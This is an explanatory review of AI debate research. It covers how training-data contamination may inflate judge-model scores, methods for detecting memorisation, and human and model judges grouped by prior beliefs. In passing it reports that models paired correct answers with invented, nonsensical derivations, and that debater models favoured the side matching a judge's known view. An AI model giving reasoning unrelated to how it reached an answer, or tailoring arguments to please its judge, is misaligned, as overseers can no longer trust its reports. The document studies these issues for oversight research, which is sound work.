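A judge model may be contaminated by training on the dataset itself, where each question appears with its marked answer, or by training only on the story. Training on the dataset helps the judge as soon as it reads the question. Training on the story alone may help only when something in the debate lets the judge recognize the story.

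### How memory changes the score

In this example with invented numbers, a naive judge chooses between two options. Without any memory of the story, it scores 60 percent with consultancy and 80 percent with debate. The table shows what happens if the judge remembers the answers to 40 percent of the questions and always trusts its memory.

| What the judge remembers | Naive judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage over naive judge | Advantage over consultancy |
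|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% of answers, from the question alone | 70 | 76 | 88 | 18 | 12 |
| 40% of answers, but only after reading quotations | 50 | 76 | 88 | 38 | 12 |

In the second row, debate has less room to help, so its advantage shrinks under both comparisons. In the third row, the naive judge seems not to know the answers because nothing has triggered its recall of them yet. The quotations then trigger that recall, and the experimenters credit debate with the improvement.

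More generally, let *m* be the share of answers that the judge remembers from the question alone, and *r* the share that it remembers only after reading quotations. On questions it doesn't remember, let its accuracy be *a* as a naive judge, *c* with consultancy and *b* with debate. Then:

advantage over the naive judge = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m* − *r*)(*b* − *a*)

advantage over consultancy = (1 − *m* − *r*)(*b* − *c*)

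Even a useless debate would appear to raise accuracy by *r*(1 − *a*), which is 20 points if *r* is 40 percent and the judge otherwise guesses. Consultancy is a better comparison in this respect, because the adviser quotes the story too. If quotations trigger the judge's memory equally often under both protocols, recognition shrinks debate's advantage over consultancy.

The first effect probably appeared in experiments on reasoning. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested new reasoning methods on four small models and found only modest gains on the maths sets MATH and GSM8K. The paper suggests the models were answering many questions from memory, which left less room for the new methods to help. On MATH, the four models had contamination scores of 26 to 71 percent, compared with about 15 percent for an older model.

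A small advantage for debate is not evidence of contamination, because a capable judge also leaves little room for debate to help. When Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge, debate's gain over consultancy shrank for this reason.

Contamination seems to matter less for debaters, even when there is no hidden text. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 50 to 82 percent after training on the test set. The training did not make it a better debater, and in some cases made it worse, so remembering the right answer evidently does not give a model the arguments for it.

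### What a naive score of 48 percent rules out

Khan and colleagues included the naive judge partly to detect contamination. In that role, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48 percent, about what guessing would give. A judge that remembers a share *m* of the answers and guesses the rest should score (1 + *m*) ÷ 2. The researchers ran model judges on 400 questions and on the 47 questions that people judged. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the true score is unlikely to be above 53 percent, and the judge could remember at most about 6 percent of the answers. With 47 questions, the standard error is 7 points, and the judge could remember as many as a quarter.

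These limits assume that a judge with no memory of the material would score 50 percent, but the best distractor may be tempting enough to lower that score, which would hide some contamination. For example, if GPT-4-Turbo would have scored 40 percent without any memory, then a score of 48 percent means that it had memorized about 13 percent of the answers.

Still, the check makes it unlikely that GPT-4-Turbo had memorised most of the marked answers. The result doesn't carry over to other models, so each new judge needs its own naive run. Kenton and colleagues ran the same baseline on all of their hidden-text sets, and they noted that judges may not need the Wikipedia articles that come with BoolQ questions. Hiding an article doesn't put a judge at much of a disadvantage if the judge already knows the facts in it.

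The naive check also doesn't rule out recognition during the debate. The question about Oda gives a judge one first name, a radio and a supply ship. The debaters then add several sentences copied word for word from the story. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, so a sentence from the original could well help the judge recall more of the plot than a question written about it decades later. This is only a possibility, and no published debate experiment appears to have tested it.

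The consultancy scores from 2024 give some indirect evidence against the judge having seen the material in training. The model judge scored 54 percent and agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90 percent of the time, so it was right at most 14 percent of the time when the adviser was dishonest.

Those advisers quoted the same stories. A judge that recognised a story and trusted its memory would have rejected the dishonest adviser, so this happened on at most 14 percent of the questions. If recognition was equally common in debates, it would account for at most 7 points of debate's 28-point advantage over the naive judge.

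This argument is weak because the judge tends to agree with its adviser. It may have remembered an answer from training and still accepted a different one from a confident adviser. In a debate, where the two sides argue for opposing answers, the same faint memory could have determined the judge's decision.

### How well models remember fiction

Whether a judge could recognise a QuALITY story depends on how much models retain of little-known fiction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of various books could be recovered from models whose weights anyone can download. More than 40 percent of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* could be recovered from several of the largest models, but for many less famous books the share was below 1 percent.

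How much of a book can be recovered from a model depends as much on the model as on the book. About 3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* was recoverable from Llama 2 70B, compared with 37 percent from Llama 3 70B, a newer model of the same size. A reassuring naive score from a 2024 judge model is therefore a poor guide to how its successors will score.

*StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with counterparts written by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between 0.4 and 1.2 percent of the pairs shared an unusual run of 13 words, and at most 0.3 percent overlapped almost word for word. The strongest matches were with classics such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *The Call of Cthulhu*. The models were not trying to recite the stories, so the comparison probably misses much of what they could recall.

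Most of QuALITY's science fiction is far more obscure than these classics, so a judge is unlikely to have memorized long stretches of it. But the judge may still remember roughly what happens, which is all it needs. *BookWorm* (2024), which introduced a dataset for describing characters in books, tested models by giving them the instructions without the story, and took the results as a sign of heavy contamination.

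### Tests that use the options or new wording

The simplest of several ways to look for contamination in a question set is to hide the question and show the model only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer this way. On SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA made with the help of language models, it scored 34 percent, where guessing would give 10. GPQA's creators had taken explicit steps to prevent such shortcuts. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, the score was 51 percent without the image or the question.

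A naive judge may score 60 percent with no memory of the material, because right and wrong options often differ in style or content. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models also beat chance from the options alone, and that longer reasoning barely helped. Experimenters can use the judge's options-only score as a baseline. Anything the judge gains when they add the question must come from common sense, general knowledge or memory.

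Experimenters can also remove questions that models can answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three strong models try this and takes a majority vote, because a single model's results are noisier. Models did much better on the full versions of these questions than on others. If a debate experiment uses this filter, the three models should not include the judge, for the same reasons that apply to any filter based on a judge's mistakes.

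A second approach is to change the wording. A model may fail on a paraphrase if it has memorised the original text rather than understood the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used paraphrases on MMLU, the set of school and college questions. It also searched the web for 513 of the questions, and flagged a question if a page contained the right answer and at least 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. A match means that a model could have seen the answer, but does not show that the model learned it.

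*Structural Chain-of-Thought* made a more precise change to GSM8K, which both Kenton and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used for debates. It gave the arithmetic operators new meanings but kept the wording, format and difficulty of the original problems. The signs of contamination disappeared, so the models' high scores on the original had come from its particular text.

Rewording is less useful for QuALITY. It can expose a judge that has memorised the dataset, but a judge that already knows a story's plot can answer a reworded question just as well.

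### Tests that look for memorised text

A completion test gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the original. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used one on models that grade essays, which is close to what a debate experiment would need. Each model received the first 150 words of 50 essays from each of two public collections, one of them available since 2012. For comparison, each model also continued artificial essays that it could not have memorised because they were written after its training. The test flagged a model if its overlap on real essays was more than three standard deviations above its overlap on artificial ones. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection exceeded that threshold.

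*KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, reports a similar result. Three leading models were given the first 35 percent of each question to complete, sometimes with the exam's name and year as a hint. They did not reproduce the questions consistently enough to suggest that their scores came mainly from memorization.

These results are good evidence against word-for-word memorization, at least for the models and texts tested. A model could still pass these tests while knowing an answer or the outline of a plot.

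Other detectors compare a model's answers across many attempts. CDD, for example, looks for nearly identical answers, which suggest that the model is reciting something. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K questions and then tested CDD on them. In one setting, CDD did no better than chance at every model size. Simpler methods, based on how predictable a text is to the model, did detect the contamination.

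It is no easier to check whether a model has trained on GPQA. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a reasoning model on test questions and measured how well various detectors could tell them from unseen ones. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For GPQA, a test of verbatim recall scored about 52 and CDD about 53, while a method that compares the model with a reference model scored 86. The paper concludes that further reinforcement learning hides the evidence, although these methods' average scores changed by less than 4 points and did not always fall.

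A clean result from one contamination detector is therefore weak evidence that a judge never saw GPQA. Memorization also poses a different risk in GPQA than in QuALITY. When the judge reads the full question in every condition, it has most of the cues for recall from the start, so memory will mainly raise the naive score and reduce debate's advantage.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even one copy of a test set in the training data made its text measurably more predictable to a model than it should have been. Contaminated models also lost more accuracy than others when they sampled words more randomly or had to write long solutions. The paper suggests using this loss of accuracy as a stress test, which would suit experimenters who cannot inspect the training data.

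### The 2026 olympiad problems

New questions avoid most of these difficulties, because a model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. Elasky and colleagues used new questions to investigate why right answers in their mathematics debates came with nonsensical steps. The models may have remembered the answers and invented the working, so the group collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months and called the set Uncontaminated Math Olympiad 2026.

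Models, most obviously the Qwen ones, still combined right answers with nonsensical steps on the new problems. Memory of those particular problems can't explain this, but new olympiad problems often resemble old ones, and a model may recognise the type. It may also find an answer by trying small cases, then write a derivation that has little to do with how it found the answer.

This matters for debate, as a problem from an older set shows. The task was to find the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer assumed, without properly proving it, that the best sequence falls by equal steps, and the critic accepted this. Because the final answer was correct, a more careful critic who objected to the missing proof would have been marked wrong.

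New problems therefore remove one cause of misleading scores, but scores can still mislead because the marking covers only the final answer. Elasky and colleagues plan to use problems graded step by step, so that each objection can be marked right or wrong separately. A new set also stops being new once developers train later models on it.

### A check for recognition

Khan and colleagues' model judge may have done better with the quotations alone than with the full debate partly because it recognized the story. But the quotations were also the best evidence the debaters could find, so a judge that had never seen the story should have done well with them too. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need passages that identify the story without helping to answer the question.

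They could run the judge on the same questions in four conditions:

1. The question and the two options.
2. The same, plus passages from the story that have no bearing on the answer.
3. The same as the first, plus the debaters' quotations.
4. The full debate.

If accuracy rises between the first and second conditions, the judge is probably remembering the story. Some passages may contain clues that the experimenters missed, so people who have never read the story should also do the first two conditions. If they improve by the same amount, the rise comes from the clues. The third condition is then the baseline for what the arguments add, because the judge has had the same reminders.

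The experimenters can then change the names in the question, the options and every line of the transcript, so that Oda becomes Lena and the moon becomes an asteroid. If the judge does worse on the renamed debates, some of its accuracy came from memory. This test takes little work because it reuses existing transcripts. With 400 questions, if renaming changes whether the judge is right on a tenth of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

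Renaming could also lower accuracy by making the text awkward. Testing the judge on a few stories written after its training would help detect this, because renaming should not change accuracy on those stories unless the editing itself causes trouble. Steady accuracy after renaming would not prove that the judge did not rely on memory, since it may recognise a distinctive plot whatever the characters are called.

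Changing the facts would be a stronger test. For QuALITY's question about the number of caves, an editor could replace the right number with one of the other options throughout the story, change the marked answer to match, and run the debate again with the old number as the wrong answer. A judge that relies on memory will choose the old number rather than follow the evidence to the new one. This method works like the redefined operators in GSM8K. It suits questions about numbers, places and objects, but a question about a character's motives might require rewriting much of the story.

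## Judges grouped by what they believed beforehand

A judge may also favour an answer before the debate because of a belief, which may be false. Michael and colleagues kept beliefs out of their experiment by using stories that their judges knew nothing about. Two later groups instead chose subjects that people already held beliefs about, recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, and compared judges who started from different beliefs.

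### Controversial claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge statements about the pandemic, such as whether surgical masks block airborne particles better than homemade cloth ones. Each claim was either true or false, so they only had to choose claims, not distractors. They started with a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o then screened the claims on six criteria, including that the wrong verdict had to seem plausible to non-experts and that people's existing beliefs had to be likely to affect their first answer. A further selection by hand left 121 claims.

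The group also chose its judges by belief, keeping 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics from the 650 who completed a survey. The sceptics thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one adviser over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges could not read the pages. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions. The table gives accuracy in percent and the advantage in percentage points.

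| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy looks three times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics, but the two groups did almost equally well with debate and differed in consultancy. When the adviser was dishonest, mainstream judges were right 29 percent of the time and sceptics 47 percent. Perhaps sceptics distrust advisers more. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage differed between the groups and got a p-value of 0.13, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

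Mainstream judges corrected 43 percent of their wrong first verdicts after a debate and 42 percent after a consultancy. They abandoned 13 percent of their right first verdicts after a debate and 36 percent after a consultancy, and this difference accounts for nearly all of debate's lead. Keeping only the claims that each judge first got wrong would have shrunk debate's advantage among these judges from 15 points to about 1.

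The two belief groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so the sceptics' views about the pandemic did not cause many extra mistakes on these claims. Someone who doubts that masks work may still agree that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The experiment therefore tested people with strong views on the subject, but not people whose views had misled them about the claims being debated.

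The order of the sessions is a bigger problem for the comparison, because all the consultancies came first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first verdicts were only about 2 points more accurate, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The overall advantage of 10 points is about three standard errors if the sessions were independent, so it is unlikely to be luck, but some of it may be due to the judges rather than to debate.

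### Wrong answers written to match a false belief

Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions on 10 scientific and technological developments that many people have heard little about, such as exascale computing and images of black holes. Each topic has a true general belief and a false one. For quantum computers, the true belief is that working machines exist, and the false one is that nobody has built any. Each topic also has 10 subtopics, each with a true statement and a false one, which makes 100 pairs of statements.

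The false statements follow from the false general belief. For example, one pair concerns a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the true statement, McKinsey expects between 2,000 and 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, and in the false one, it expects the first working quantum computer by then. Anyone who thinks that none exists yet will naturally pick the false statement.

These wrong answers should tempt people with one particular misconception, whereas QuALITY's best distractor should tempt any careless reader. This happened in the main debate group, where 62 percent of judges with the true general belief chose the right statement before the debate, compared with 20 percent of those with the false one.

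A drawback of this method is that one fact can settle all 10 questions on a topic. An honest debater who convinces the judge that Concorde carried passengers has mostly refuted every false statement about supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used this overlap in a separate condition, where judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the question before the debate and 58.4 percent on the new one after it. With only 89 judges, the increase could easily be due to chance.

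Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources and matched each false one to its true counterpart in length and detail, but no outside expert checked the statements. The debaters and advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had to reason from the general belief behind their statement and were forbidden to concede. They were not told what the judge believed, which was a sensible precaution because models that knew the judge's viewpoint in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tended to choose the side that matched it.

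### Did debate beat consultancy for people?

The study collected 507 human judgments, one per person, across five conditions. In two conditions, judges read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges, so their answers at that point also measure debate alone. The table shows the four groups that answered the same question twice. The last two columns are counts of judges, calculated from the published percentages.

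| Group | Judges | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussed with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Carro and colleagues base their main result on the first two rows. The rise in the debate-only group is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and consultancy produced no rise. But a significant change in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. After treatment, 53 of 92 judges were right with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy. The gap is 8.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.6. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time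 in four.

Some of the debate-only group's 16-point rise in accuracy could be regression to the mean. The group started 10 points below the consultancy group, but that difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so it was probably due to chance. If the debate had merely made everyone guess again, accuracy would have returned to about 50 percent, which would account for more than half of the rise.

Judges dropped 4 of 38 right answers (11 percent) and 19 of 54 wrong ones (35 percent), a difference of about three standard errors. If they had been guessing again, they would have dropped right answers as readily as wrong ones. In consultancy, they dropped 44 percent of right answers and 41 percent of wrong ones.

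The low start also lowered the final score. If the debate-only judges had started at 51.3 percent and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have finished at about 63 percent. Their gain would be 12 points instead of 16, but their advantage over consultancy would be 14 points instead of 9. A 14-point advantage is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

The other two debate groups provide a better check, because both started near 50 percent. The three debate groups together had 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. That gain is nearly four standard errors, and an unlucky start can't explain it, so debate did improve these judges' answers. It is less certain that debate helped more than consultancy. The pooled lead over consultancy is also about 10 points, but that is only 1.6 standard errors because the consultancy group is so small. The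 tasks also differed, since consultancy judges had to question the adviser while debate judges only read a transcript.

The one clear effect of consultancy was to make judges more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy slipped. In the debate-only group, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

### Equal numbers of true and false believers

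Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges in each condition to hold the false general belief. The numbers holding each belief were often close to equal already, and where they were not, a script removed judges at random from the larger group. The split was still not always even: the debate-only condition had 47 judges with the true belief and 45 with the false one, while the consultancy condition had 48 and 32.

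An experiment with both kinds of judge can detect debate misleading people as well as correcting them. In the debate-only group, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among false believers and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among true believers. False believers gained more mainly because they had more mistakes to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers for both kinds of judge, 13 of 36 among false believers and 6 of 18 among true believers. False believers still finished below 50 percent.

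Grouping people by their general belief also avoids the mistake of sorting them by their baseline answer. Carro and colleagues asked about the general belief first and measured the baseline with a separate question. In one breakdown, Rahman and colleagues sorted sessions by whether the judge's first verdict was right. In 90 of their consultancies, the judge started out wrong and the adviser argued for the same wrong verdict, but the judge still ended up right in 17 of them. Some of these judges presumably saw through the adviser, and others may never have been sure of their first verdict.

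Balancing the belief groups makes the overall average less realistic. The table uses the debate-only results for each group to show what the average would be if false believers were rarer or more common.

| Share with the false belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
| 50% | 41% | 57% | 16 points |
| 90% | 24% | 47% | 23 points |

The same debates could therefore produce a gain of 10 points or 23, depending on who is judging. When nearly everyone holds the false belief, the gain is largest but final accuracy is lowest, and a majority vote of such judges would usually be wrong. Readers can do this calculation for any population if the experimenters publish each group's results and its share before balancing. The calculation matters more for Rahman and colleagues, who picked equal numbers from each group out of a much larger pool,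 than for Carro and colleagues, whose participants were already fairly evenly split.

### Do high starting scores explain the model judges?

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates, showing each debate in both orders. The models started with much higher scores than people, probably because they had learned the facts in training. The table shows results for five of these models when they judged without an assigned belief, with counts again calculated from the percentages.

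| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |

A high starting score can turn a gain into a loss. Judges in the human debate-only group started at 41 percent, corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers, and switched away from 11 percent of their right ones. A judge who started at 85 percent and changed answers at those rates would lose about 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 also switched away from 11 percent of its right answers, and it lost 6 points overall. If it had started at 41 percent and changed answers at the same rates, it would have gained about 6.

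The starting score explains a good deal, but it can't explain everything. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same score as Claude Sonnet 4 and went up. Their changes differ by 12 points, well over two standard errors even if the two orders of each debate count as a single observation. Gemini 3 Flash had the least room to improve, yet it improved without changing any right answer to a wrong one.

Smaller models had more room to improve but did worse. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B started with accuracy between 68 and 75 percent, and all three fell, with Gemma dropping from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Much of the problem was the order of the arguments, since a judge that mostly sides with the first speaker will do badly whatever its starting accuracy. Gemma was right 68 percent of the time when the honest side came first and 27 percent when it came second.

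Carro and colleagues also lowered the starting scores by telling each model in its instructions that it held either the true or the false general belief. Average accuracy before the debate fell to between 50 and 54 percent for the five models in the table. If high starting scores had been hiding a benefit from debate, all five models should now have shown it. Two did, with Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 10 points and GPT-4o gaining 7. The other three changed by less than 2 points. Among judges told to hold the false belief, accuracy fell after the debate from 13 to 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2.

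However, an assigned belief may be a poor substitute for a real one. The judge's instructions were to answer from the assigned belief and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got a different result when they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. It scored 78.5 percent after debates in which the debaters also knew these details, compared with 69.8 percent with no assigned identity. Half of the human judges were sceptics, so taking on their beliefs seems unlikely to have made the model better at finding the truth.

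Another possible explanation is that some judges had little to learn from the debaters, as Elasky and colleagues found in some of their code experiments. Carro and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, but they do not report how well Opus does on these questions by itself. Having Opus answer all 100 questions before any debate would be an easy way to find out.
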